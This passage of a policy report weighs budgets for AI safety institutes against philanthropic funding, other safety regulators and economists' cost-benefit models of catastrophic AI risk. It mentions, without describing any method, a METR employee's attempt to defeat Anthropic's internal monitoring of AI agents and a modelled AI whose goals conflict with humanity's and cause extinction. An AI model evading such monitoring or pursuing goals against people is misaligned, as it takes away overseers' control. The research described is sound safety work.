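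The ratios therefore don't show whether £90 million is too little. If an institute could find every serious fault for £20 million, a budget of 3% of the cost of a training run would be enough, but even 50% would be useless if companies refused to give the institute access.

### What a flat budget buys

An institute would need more money each year even to do the same amount of testing, because it buys compute and other inputs in the same markets as the companies. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and TMTPost put the short-term part at $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. Anthropic is avoiding these prices by signing long contracts. Nolan reported that it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A public body whose budget can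 change at the next spending review can't sign such contracts, although AISI's priority access to public supercomputers partly protects it from these prices.

Other prices are falling. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of a given amount of computing work is dropping fast as chips and software improve, even as total spending rises. Nolan also found that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. An institute that pays for models by use would benefit from such cuts, but it is unclear whether its total compute bill for the same tests would rise or fall.

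Pay is a more predictable problem. Most people who can test a frontier model can also help build one, and companies with billions of dollars to spend compete for them. Suppose AISI had stayed on its planned £60 million a year, and assume specialist pay rose by 10% a year. In the second year, the budget would buy £60 million ÷ 1.1 = £54.5 million of work at 2026/27 pay, and each later year would divide by 1.1 again. The middle column assumes that the whole budget goes on specialists. The last column assumes that half does and that other prices stay the same, which is closer to reality for an institute that also pays for computing and administration.

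| Year | What £60 million buys if all of it goes on specialists | What it buys if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60.0 million | £60.0 million |
| 2027/28 | £54.5 million | £57.1 million |
| 2028/29 | £49.6 million | £54.3 million |
| 2029/30 | £45.1 million | £51.5 million |

By 2029/30 the institute would have lost 25% of its buying power in the first case and 14% in the second. In the first case, money that once paid for 100 specialists would pay for 75. The result depends heavily on how fast pay is assumed to rise. If the whole budget went on specialists, the loss would be 14% with pay rising at 5% a year and 42% at 20%.

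In the first case, AISI would have needed £6.0 million more in 2027/28, £12.6 million more in 2028/29 and £19.9 million more in 2029/30 to keep its original staffing, a total of £38.5 million. In the second case, it would have needed half as much. The extra £120 million would cover either sum and leave at least £81 million for new work. If AISI then went back to £60 million in 2030/31, it would need another £28 million that year in the first case to employ as many specialists as £60 million paid for in 2026/27.

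## How do the budgets compare with philanthropic safety funding and with other safety regulators?

Charitable donors now give far more to AI safety than any government spends on its institute. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, nearly three times AISI's average annual budget of £90 million ($121 million). Older safety regulators also have more money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about $970 million for fiscal 2026, and the Food and Drug Administration has about $7 billion a year.

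Donors matter to an institute because they pay for similar work and compete with it for staff. The regulators' budgets are a rough guide to what governments have been willing to pay for safety in other industries.

### Charitable funding

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The totals cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly training and recruiting people), but exclude a separate biosecurity programme.

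A commitment can cover several years, so these totals overstate what grantees spend in any one year. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, will receive its $70 million over two years.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects estimates for thirteen funders. The table shows the six largest, with Coefficient Giving's own figures in the top row.

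| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical research, security, training and recruitment |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | AI model safety, biological and cyber defence, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | AI safety grants, mostly recommended to wealthy donors |
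| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare and some other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | Safety and governance work, mainly in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly AI, with some other causes |

Manifund's estimates for the thirteen funders total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, or 15 times AISI's average budget. The 2026 total is partly a forecast, and it counts some money twice because several funders give to each other. Some forecasts are also weak. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. But if Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion and the other twelve give only half of what Manifund expects, the total would still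 be $1.4 billion.

More than half of the expected money comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also contributing $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. If Tuna and Moskovitz changed their priorities, AI safety charities would lose more money than AISI and CAISI receive combined.

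The funders also define safety differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, but its 2026 grants also include more than $1 million for research on ageing and a smaller sum for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the fund's grant money in 2025, about $30 million of the $35 million, went to AI.

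The OpenAI Foundation has the broadest definition. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described four priorities for the foundation's "AI resilience" programme: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and studying how AI affects young people. Only the work on controlling models closely matches what an AI safety institute does. If the four priorities received equal shares of $250 million, that work would get about $62 million.

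The OpenAI Foundation is growing fast. It made $7.6 million of grants in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and the $1 billion covers all its programmes, including medical research. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the company whose models its grantees may have to criticise. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid that problem. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, as Manifund reports.

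Other company money is smaller or comes in kind. The leading developers and several philanthropists set up a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023. It had a little over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and it now seems to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year at face value, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

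### Independent evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the non-profit whose work most resembles an institute's. It tests AI agents to find out whether their developers could lose control of them, and it examined GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile of the charity, gives its 2025 operating budget as $8.2 million and its revenue as $13.6 million. METR's budget was slightly below CAISI's $10 million ceiling and about 7% of AISI's average budget, though METR covers fewer kinds of risk than AISI.

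METR's budget will soon be much bigger. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It did not say how long the money should last, but $71 million spread over three years would be about $24 million a year, nearly three times its 2025 budget and more than twice CAISI's ceiling.

Epoch AI, which mainly measures AI progress rather than testing for danger, is growing too. Coefficient Giving has promised it $68 million over three years, and Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, a third of that sum. FAR.AI, a research group, secured commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). A few years ago, a government that wanted outside expertise on frontier models had almost nobody to hire, but it can now choose from several organisations, some with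 more money than the American institute.

The public and charitable budgets also overlap. METR names AISI among its funders and has a contract to help the EU AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. Private donors contribute to AISI's Alignment Project, which now has more than £27 million ($36 million). Adding the budgets together would therefore count some grants twice.

Donors can also make an institute's work more expensive. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that fundraising limits how many it can recruit. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, was a third larger than AISI's average annual budget. It went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who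 was previously AISI's chief scientist.

### What a government body can do that a grantee cannot

Government testers can use classified material. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, they need to know which steps people usually fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. An institute can give the material to staff with security clearance, run the test on secure computers and pass the result to the intelligence agencies. A charity could do some of this under contract, but officials would decide what it saw and whether it could publish. It would also need much stronger security than most charities have. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

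Advising ministers directly is also easier from inside government, as the AISI directors' letter to the prime minister showed. Outsiders can reach politicians too, as METR's president, Chris Painter, did in September 2026 when he gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. But he was advising legislators in public, without access to the confidential papers or private meetings in which a government settles its position.

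The third advantage is the authority to negotiate for the state. When the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI in 2026, the dispute was between two governments, and no charity could have settled it. The advantage is smaller for ordinary access to models. METR tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its official status.

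Grantees also have advantages. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it, which would be remarkably fast for a government department. A charity can also publish findings that embarrass ministers. The case for government capacity is therefore strongest for work involving secret information or state decisions, and weaker for general research that a university or charity could do equally well.

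### What other safety regulators cost

The table compares three American and three British regulators. The budgets for the US nuclear and aviation regulators come from the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) and the FAA's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Submission*. The other four budgets are round numbers for 2024/25 or fiscal 2025. Those budgets, the staff numbers for the same four regulators, and all the industry revenues could each be off by a fifth.

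| Regulator | Annual budget | Staff | Industry revenue | Budget ÷ revenue | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $972 million (appropriated) | 2,800 | $40 billion | 2.4% | 84% |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), safety office | $1.80 billion (appropriated) | 7,500 | $250 billion | 0.7% | Very little |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | $7 billion | 17,000 | $3.9 trillion | 0.2% | About half |
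| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | £110 million ($147 million) | 700 | £7 billion | 1.6% | Nearly all |
| UK medicines regulator (MHRA) | £180 million ($241 million) | 1,300 | £35 billion | 0.5% | Most |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority | £190 million ($255 million) | 1,500 | £40 billion | 0.5% | Nearly all |

Industry revenue is hard to define. The NRC figure is the value of the electricity from American nuclear plants, about 780 million megawatt-hours at $50 each. The British nuclear figure combines about £3 billion of electricity sales with about £4 billion of mostly public spending on cleaning up old sites. The FAA figure covers American airlines but not aircraft makers, and including their revenue would lower the percentage. The FDA figure is what Americans spend on everything the agency oversees, mostly food.

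These regulators cost between 0.2% and 2.4% of their industries' revenue. We can apply that range to AI by assuming that the leading developers have a combined annual revenue of $100 billion. That figure is probably low, since Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

- At the FDA's 0.18%, oversight of AI would cost $180 million a year.
- At the FAA's 0.7%, it would cost $700 million.
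- At the NRC's 2.4%, it would cost $2.4 billion.

AISI's $121 million is 0.12% of the same revenue and CAISI's $10 million is 0.01%, so both fall below the range. But AISI's percentage compares a national budget with worldwide sales, while the table compares the Civil Aviation Authority's budget with British aviation only. If Britain accounts for 5% of AI developers' sales, the comparable revenue is $5 billion and the range becomes $9 million to $120 million. AISI's budget would then be about the same share of industry revenue as the NRC's, which is the highest in the table.

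Neither basis is clearly right. Britain needs to know about a dangerous model wherever the developer sells it. But most of the benefit from finding a fault goes to people in other countries, and British taxpayers might reasonably not want to pay the full cost.

### Why the comparison is weak

Besides testing, the regulators license companies and individuals, inspect them for years afterwards and punish those who break the rules. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* counts 7,066 certificates held by aircraft operators, 1,312 approved manufacturers and more than 1.4 million active pilots, all overseen by the agency's safety office. AISI deals with a few developers and has no rules to enforce.

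A fairer comparison would use only the part of each regulator that examines new products. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which checks designs before aircraft enter service, received $379 million in fiscal 2026, about a fifth of the safety office's budget. The NRC expects to bill $188 million for specific licensing reviews, inspections and other services, also about a fifth of its total. A fifth of the earlier range for AI, which is based on worldwide revenue, is $36 million to $480 million a year. AISI's budget falls inside this range and CAISI's falls below it.

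Even the certification budget leaves out some of the cost of checking aircraft. The FAA authorises about 8,450 outside people and organisations to do part of its work. Some are aircraft makers, which pay their own employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. AI developers also test their own models at their own expense, so a full comparison would count private spending in both industries.

The budgets also reflect political history. In its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the NRC requests $892 million for fiscal 2027, 8% less than the year before, with 196 fewer staff. Its workforce would be 18% smaller than in 2018. The number of American reactors has changed little since then, so the cut reflects a change in policy. The ratio of budget to revenue doesn't measure safety either. If electricity prices doubled, the NRC's ratio would fall from 2.4% to 1.2% even if it kept all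 its inspectors.

These figures don't show whether the last dollar spent on each regulator prevented a dollar of harm. Congress may have spent too much on nuclear oversight or too little on food inspection, and an AI budget based on either would then be too large or too small as well.

### How fee funding works

Five of the six regulators charge the companies they oversee. The NRC publishes the fullest account of how it sets its fees. By law, the fees must recover approximately all of its budget, excluding certain activities. It calculated its fiscal 2026 fees in three steps.

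1. It started with its budget of $971.5 million and subtracted $152.6 million for excluded work, including some security and international activities and discounts for small companies and universities. Taxpayers cover that part.
2. It estimated that it would collect $188.2 million by billing companies for work done for them, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant.
3. It divided the remaining $630.6 million or so into annual fees for each class of licence holder, payable however little attention a particular company needs.

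The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each operating reactor an annual fee of $5.55 million, or $5.88 million with the charge for spent fuel, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. A typical reactor sells about $410 million of electricity a year, so the combined fee is about 1.4% of its revenue.

The NRC charges $337 an hour for billed work, which is its salaries and overheads ($788.9 million) divided by the 2.34 million hours its staff spend directly on its programmes. The rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because the overheads were spread over about 120 fewer of these staff. A regulator that loses staff can therefore charge more per hour while doing less work.

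The same method gives a rough price for testing an AI model. A hundred technical staff at AISI, each working the NRC's 1,481 productive hours a year, would provide about 148,000 hours. Dividing AISI's $121 million budget by those hours gives about $820 an hour. The rate is this high partly because the budget also covers grants and computing. Ten people testing a model for six weeks would work 2,400 hours. This would cost about $2 million at AISI's rate and $0.8 million at the NRC's, or at most 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

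The biggest developers could also easily afford annual fees. If six companies split AISI's entire £90 million equally, each would pay £15 million ($20 million), about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. At the same fee, a small company with $100 million in revenue would pay a fifth of it. A government could avoid this by charging in proportion to revenue or by exempting small developers. The NRC gives discounts to small companies and charges developers of advanced reactors a reduced hourly rate, with public money covering part of the difference.

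Nuclear fees are a poor model for two other reasons. Companies pay the NRC because they need its licence to operate, whereas British developers need nothing from AISI. If AISI charged for voluntary tests, companies would have a new reason to refuse them, so compulsory fees would probably require a new law. Some of the models that most need testing also have no obvious payer. For example, AISI tests open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose Chinese developer could refuse to pay. Taxpayers would still have to fund that work, as well as advice to ministers and research that benefits everyone.

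### Stability or capture?

Supporters hope that fees will give a regulator a steady income that grows with its industry, so that it does not compete with hospitals and schools for public money. A dedicated levy might have spared AISI the uncertainty over its planned budget cut.

The NRC's experience with fees is not very encouraging. Fees cover 84% of its budget, but Congress still votes on the total, and the administration proposed an 8% cut. Because the NRC sets fees to recover its approved budget, growth in nuclear power lowers each company's share but doesn't automatically pay for more inspectors. A levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue would grow with the industry, but it would fall in a slump, possibly just when struggling companies were cutting their own spending on safety.

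Politicians can also change the terms. After an executive order from President Trump, the NRC capped what it can bill for each review that ends in a final safety evaluation. It argues that the caps will make costs predictable and the agency more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports fee reform but disputes that caps will improve efficiency, and asked the NRC to leave them out. If a review proves harder than expected, the agency will have to find the extra money elsewhere or do less work. A fixed price for testing AI would create the same problem, since the models that need the most investigation are often the ones that surprise the testers.

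The main objection to fees is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control. The FDA is the usual example. Since 1992, drug companies have paid it fees to review new medicines. Every five years the agency negotiates the terms with the industry, including target times for decisions, before Congress renews the fees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that medicines approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Even if they were right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees, not from the fees alone.

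METR avoids the problem by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses, and Barnes acknowledged that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The risk is greatest with voluntary payments, because a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. A company can't withhold a fee set by law, though it can lobby to reduce it.

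Companies sometimes want their regulator to be well funded. AIA, the American aerospace trade association, has asked Congress to keep funding for the FAA's certification service at or above $379.2 million. Manufacturers lose money while new designs wait for approval, so they want the FAA to have enough engineers to review them. AI developers might support a bigger institute if its tests helped them sell models to governments and banks. They would have less reason to support research that might show a profitable product was unsafe to release, so an institute that depended on their goodwill could learn to approve models quickly but remain bad at finding problems that would delay a release.

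Tax funding does not prevent capture either. The FAA gets about 95% of its operations money from a trust fund financed by taxes on passengers, freight and fuel, and Boeing does not pay it an annual fee. The agency still relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then tightened supervision of such employees, and the FAA has since introduced clearer procedures for dealing with companies that interfere with their work. The FAA's weakness was that it knew less about the aircraft than Boeing did. AI safety institutes also depend on developers for information and access, however they are funded.

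## How much is it worth paying to reduce catastrophic risk from AI?

Economists' estimates of how much it is worth paying to reduce catastrophic AI risk are far larger than any institute's budget. The more conservative estimates are about $1 billion a year for the United States, a hundred times CAISI's $10 million budget, and the highest exceed a tenth of total consumption.

These calculations start from the lives at risk, so they could show what protection is worth, not just what governments usually pay for it. Valuing the lives is fairly routine, but it is hard to know how much risk each dollar removes. Nobody has measured this, so every calculation relies on an assumed figure.

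### Jones's model

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) built a model on this comparison. His main results count only people alive today.

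Jones cites COVID-19 as evidence that people make sacrifices on this scale. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison also favours his argument, because people in 2020 were reacting to a disease that was already killing people.

In the model, a typical person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and the chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

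u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the welfare from consumption now, V is the welfare from the rest of life for someone who survives, and β reduces V because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much welfare in lost consumption as it gains in a better chance of survival. If s is the share of income spent, that condition becomes:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

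The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He considers 1% a reasonable figure for the risk over the next two decades. The value of life, $10 million, is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

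His full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that each year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of that removable half. The total risk therefore falls to 0.75% after the first year's worth of GDP and to 0.625% after the second. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this share varies when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

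| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
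| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending lowers the best share from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed. A high figure in the table can therefore mean that safety work is expensive but the stakes are high enough to justify the spending, so it is not evidence that the work is good value.

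Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing uncertain inputs at random, such as a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed the starting risk to go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in 12.8% of the runs.

### What the headline figures hide

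In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend is zero because the first dollar would return a dollar or less. In Jones's model, that return is the effectiveness of spending multiplied by people's willingness to pay, which is the most they would give up to reduce the risk.

In Jones's baseline, willingness to pay is 60% of a year's GDP. He lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger comes, and multiplies it by 0.5%, the half of the 1% risk that can be removed. He approximates effectiveness as 0.5 × 10 years = 5, so the first dollar returns about 5 × 0.6 = $3. The exact value for effectiveness is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5) = 6.93, which gives a return of about $4.20.

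A return of $3 or $4 leaves little room for error when the inputs are this uncertain. If spending were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the first dollar would return about 60 cents and the best budget would be zero. The same would be true if the starting risk were 0.1%.

The best share of GDP to spend in the model is also almost always either zero or more than 1%. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%, but if it would remove less than about 15%, the best share is zero. Only 1.8% of the simulations fall between zero and 1% of GDP, the range that contains every real institute's budget. This is because the hundred-billionth dollar in the model is nearly as effective as the first. Real safety work is unlikely to be like that. A few tests may reveal a lot for very little money, and a government could sensibly fund only those.

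The annual percentages also look too high by Jones's own valuation of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending against ten years of income but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption. That is only 18 times ten years' consumption. With this correction, the return on the first dollar falls from $4.20 to about 42 cents, and the baseline justifies no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. The simulations use the same set-up, so their averages are probably too high as well.

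The simpler formula holds up better under this correction. Its 1.8% becomes a one-off total, equal to 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. That is still 5,600 times CAISI's budget. But the formula assumes an elasticity of 0.01 however little the country spends. This guarantees that some spending is worthwhile, because it implies that the first dollars remove risk extremely cheaply. Whether they actually do matters more to a small institute than anything else in the model.

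Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He doubts that developers will provide the money voluntarily, since each gains by racing ahead whatever the others do. One of his suggestions is a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

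### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Governments already have rules for deciding whether a life-saving policy is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the American ones to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they put the cost of the package at less than $400 billion over a decade. Their calculation has four steps:

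1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
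4. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent, and it would break even if it cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Several of the assumptions are deliberately conservative. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

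The conclusion depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they support with a thought experiment rather than measurements. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but they offer no data that would rule out a sceptic's estimate of one in ten thousand.

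The calculation is also weaker evidence about AI spending than it seems. The measures that Shulman and Thornley price individually add up to about $320 billion, and about $300 billion of that is for pandemics, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. They allot up to $10 billion over the decade to AI safety and governance. The whole package could be worth its cost because of the pandemic measures, whether or not the AI money is well spent.

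Even so, $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, about a hundred times CAISI's $10 million. At Shulman and Thornley's valuation, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Charitable funders worldwide may already give more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the useful work they had in mind may no longer be short of money, and a government would have to ask what its own contribution adds.

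The answer also depends on a country's population. Britain has about a fifth as many people as America, so the same cut in risk is worth about a fifth as much to the British if they count only themselves. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their conservative test for the United States alone but could pass it for a group of countries.

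### The price of perfect safety

The largest figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. The paper estimates the most humanity should be willing to pay each year, forever, to eliminate this risk, rather than how much it should spend.

Growiec and Prettner imagine a future in which AI makes the main decisions in the economy and growth has jumped to between 5% and 40% a year. In the risky version, there is a 1% chance that the AI's goals conflict with ours and it causes extinction immediately. If that doesn't happen, there is a further 1% chance that nobody can correct the AI when its goals later go wrong, and extinction follows after 50 years. They find that people should give up at least 10% of their consumption each year to escape both risks. To escape a 10% chance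 of immediate extinction, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption each year.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. This makes surviving to enjoy decades of explosive growth enormously valuable. With 5% growth and a 5% discount rate, escaping the two 1% risks is worth 12% of consumption, but with 40% growth and a 0.2% discount rate, it is worth 98%.

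They also set the value of being alive very high. Their results imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed for survival, roughly as if a person could live on a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth nearly 11 years of consumption, before any growth. Jones's figures imply about 4.5, since he values 40 remaining years at 180 years of consumption. If today's consumption were 47 times the minimum, the 12% would fall to about 5%.

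The AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate probably doesn't justify paying 10%, although Growiec and Prettner say it does. The two 1% risks apply only once AI has taken over, which LeCun thinks extremely unlikely, and the overall risk estimate that Growiec and Prettner attribute to him is below 0.01%. The 10% price is for avoiding a risk of about 2%, some 200 times higher, so someone who shares LeCun's view has no reason to pay it today.

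The results also change drastically with the assumed risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction that humanity should accept in exchange for 30% growth. It is 45% with their lower setting for risk aversion, which also produced the 10% figure, but 0.28% with the setting they consider realistic. They warn that economists have little experience applying such measures to extinction, and they urge caution in reading the results.

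Even if every assumption held, the 10% would be the most worth paying to remove the risk completely, which no institute or research programme can offer to do. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth roughly a hundredth of that price, or a little more.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and critics object that the available estimates are only opinions. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate one. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which reviews cost-benefit studies of such risks, finds that most of the studies rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion for this reason.

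Experts disagree enormously about the risk. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist), with 0.38% for a group of forecasters chosen for their good records and 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted the answers by an implausible amount.

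The best budget can depend on which expert's forecast is used and when the risk falls. If the forecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the rest of the century, it comes to about 0.05% a decade. By Jones's uncorrected formula, the first dollar then returns about 20 cents, so the best budget is zero. If the whole 0.38% falls in the next ten years, the first dollar returns $1.60, which supports spending a great deal.

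Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as the risk exceeds some low value. Their arithmetic partly supports this. They calculate the benefit from the reduction in risk, so the total risk matters only as a limit on that reduction. No programme can cut a 0.01% risk by 0.1 percentage points.

Disagreement is also a weak reason to ignore the pessimists. Suppose a minister thinks there is one chance in ten that the risk is 10%, and nine in ten that it is 0.01%. The average is about 1%, and almost all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. Averaging is the correct way to combine the two views, but it makes the budget depend heavily on how much weight she gives to a small group of people with no track record to judge them by.

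In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of catastrophe from AI. They argue instead from the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not delay preventing serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. This is a reason to do something, but it is little help to a finance ministry choosing between spending £60 million and £90 million.

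### When the worst cases dominate

A different objection is that expected values stop working when the worst outcomes are bad enough. The economist Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009. He showed that the probabilities of rare catastrophes tend to have a "fat tail", in which the chance of a loss shrinks slowly as its size grows. This happens because data on extreme events are limited and can't rule out damage much larger than any seen so far.

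Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each loss ten times larger is a tenth as likely. Every loss in this series adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each loss ten times larger were a hundredth as likely instead, the losses would add $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and so on, and the total would be about $11 billion.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe is unlimited. Society should then be willing to pay almost anything for a small reduction in risk, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. The theorem also can't help decide whether the next dollar should go to AI, pandemics or climate change if all three have unlimited expected losses.

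The main critic was another climate economist, Nordhaus (2011), who argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on both the shape of the uncertainty and people's attitudes to risk. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, he concluded that the right amount of protection also depends on how well society can learn about a danger and act on what it learns. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

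The models of AI risk avoid infinite losses by limiting how much can be lost. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, counts the lives of the present population at a fixed value. For 340 million Americans at $10 million each, the largest possible loss is $3,400 trillion. How much is worth paying depends on where that limit is set. Adding one future generation raised Jones's optimal spending share from 15.8% to 29.5%, and adding every generation that might ever live would raise it much further.

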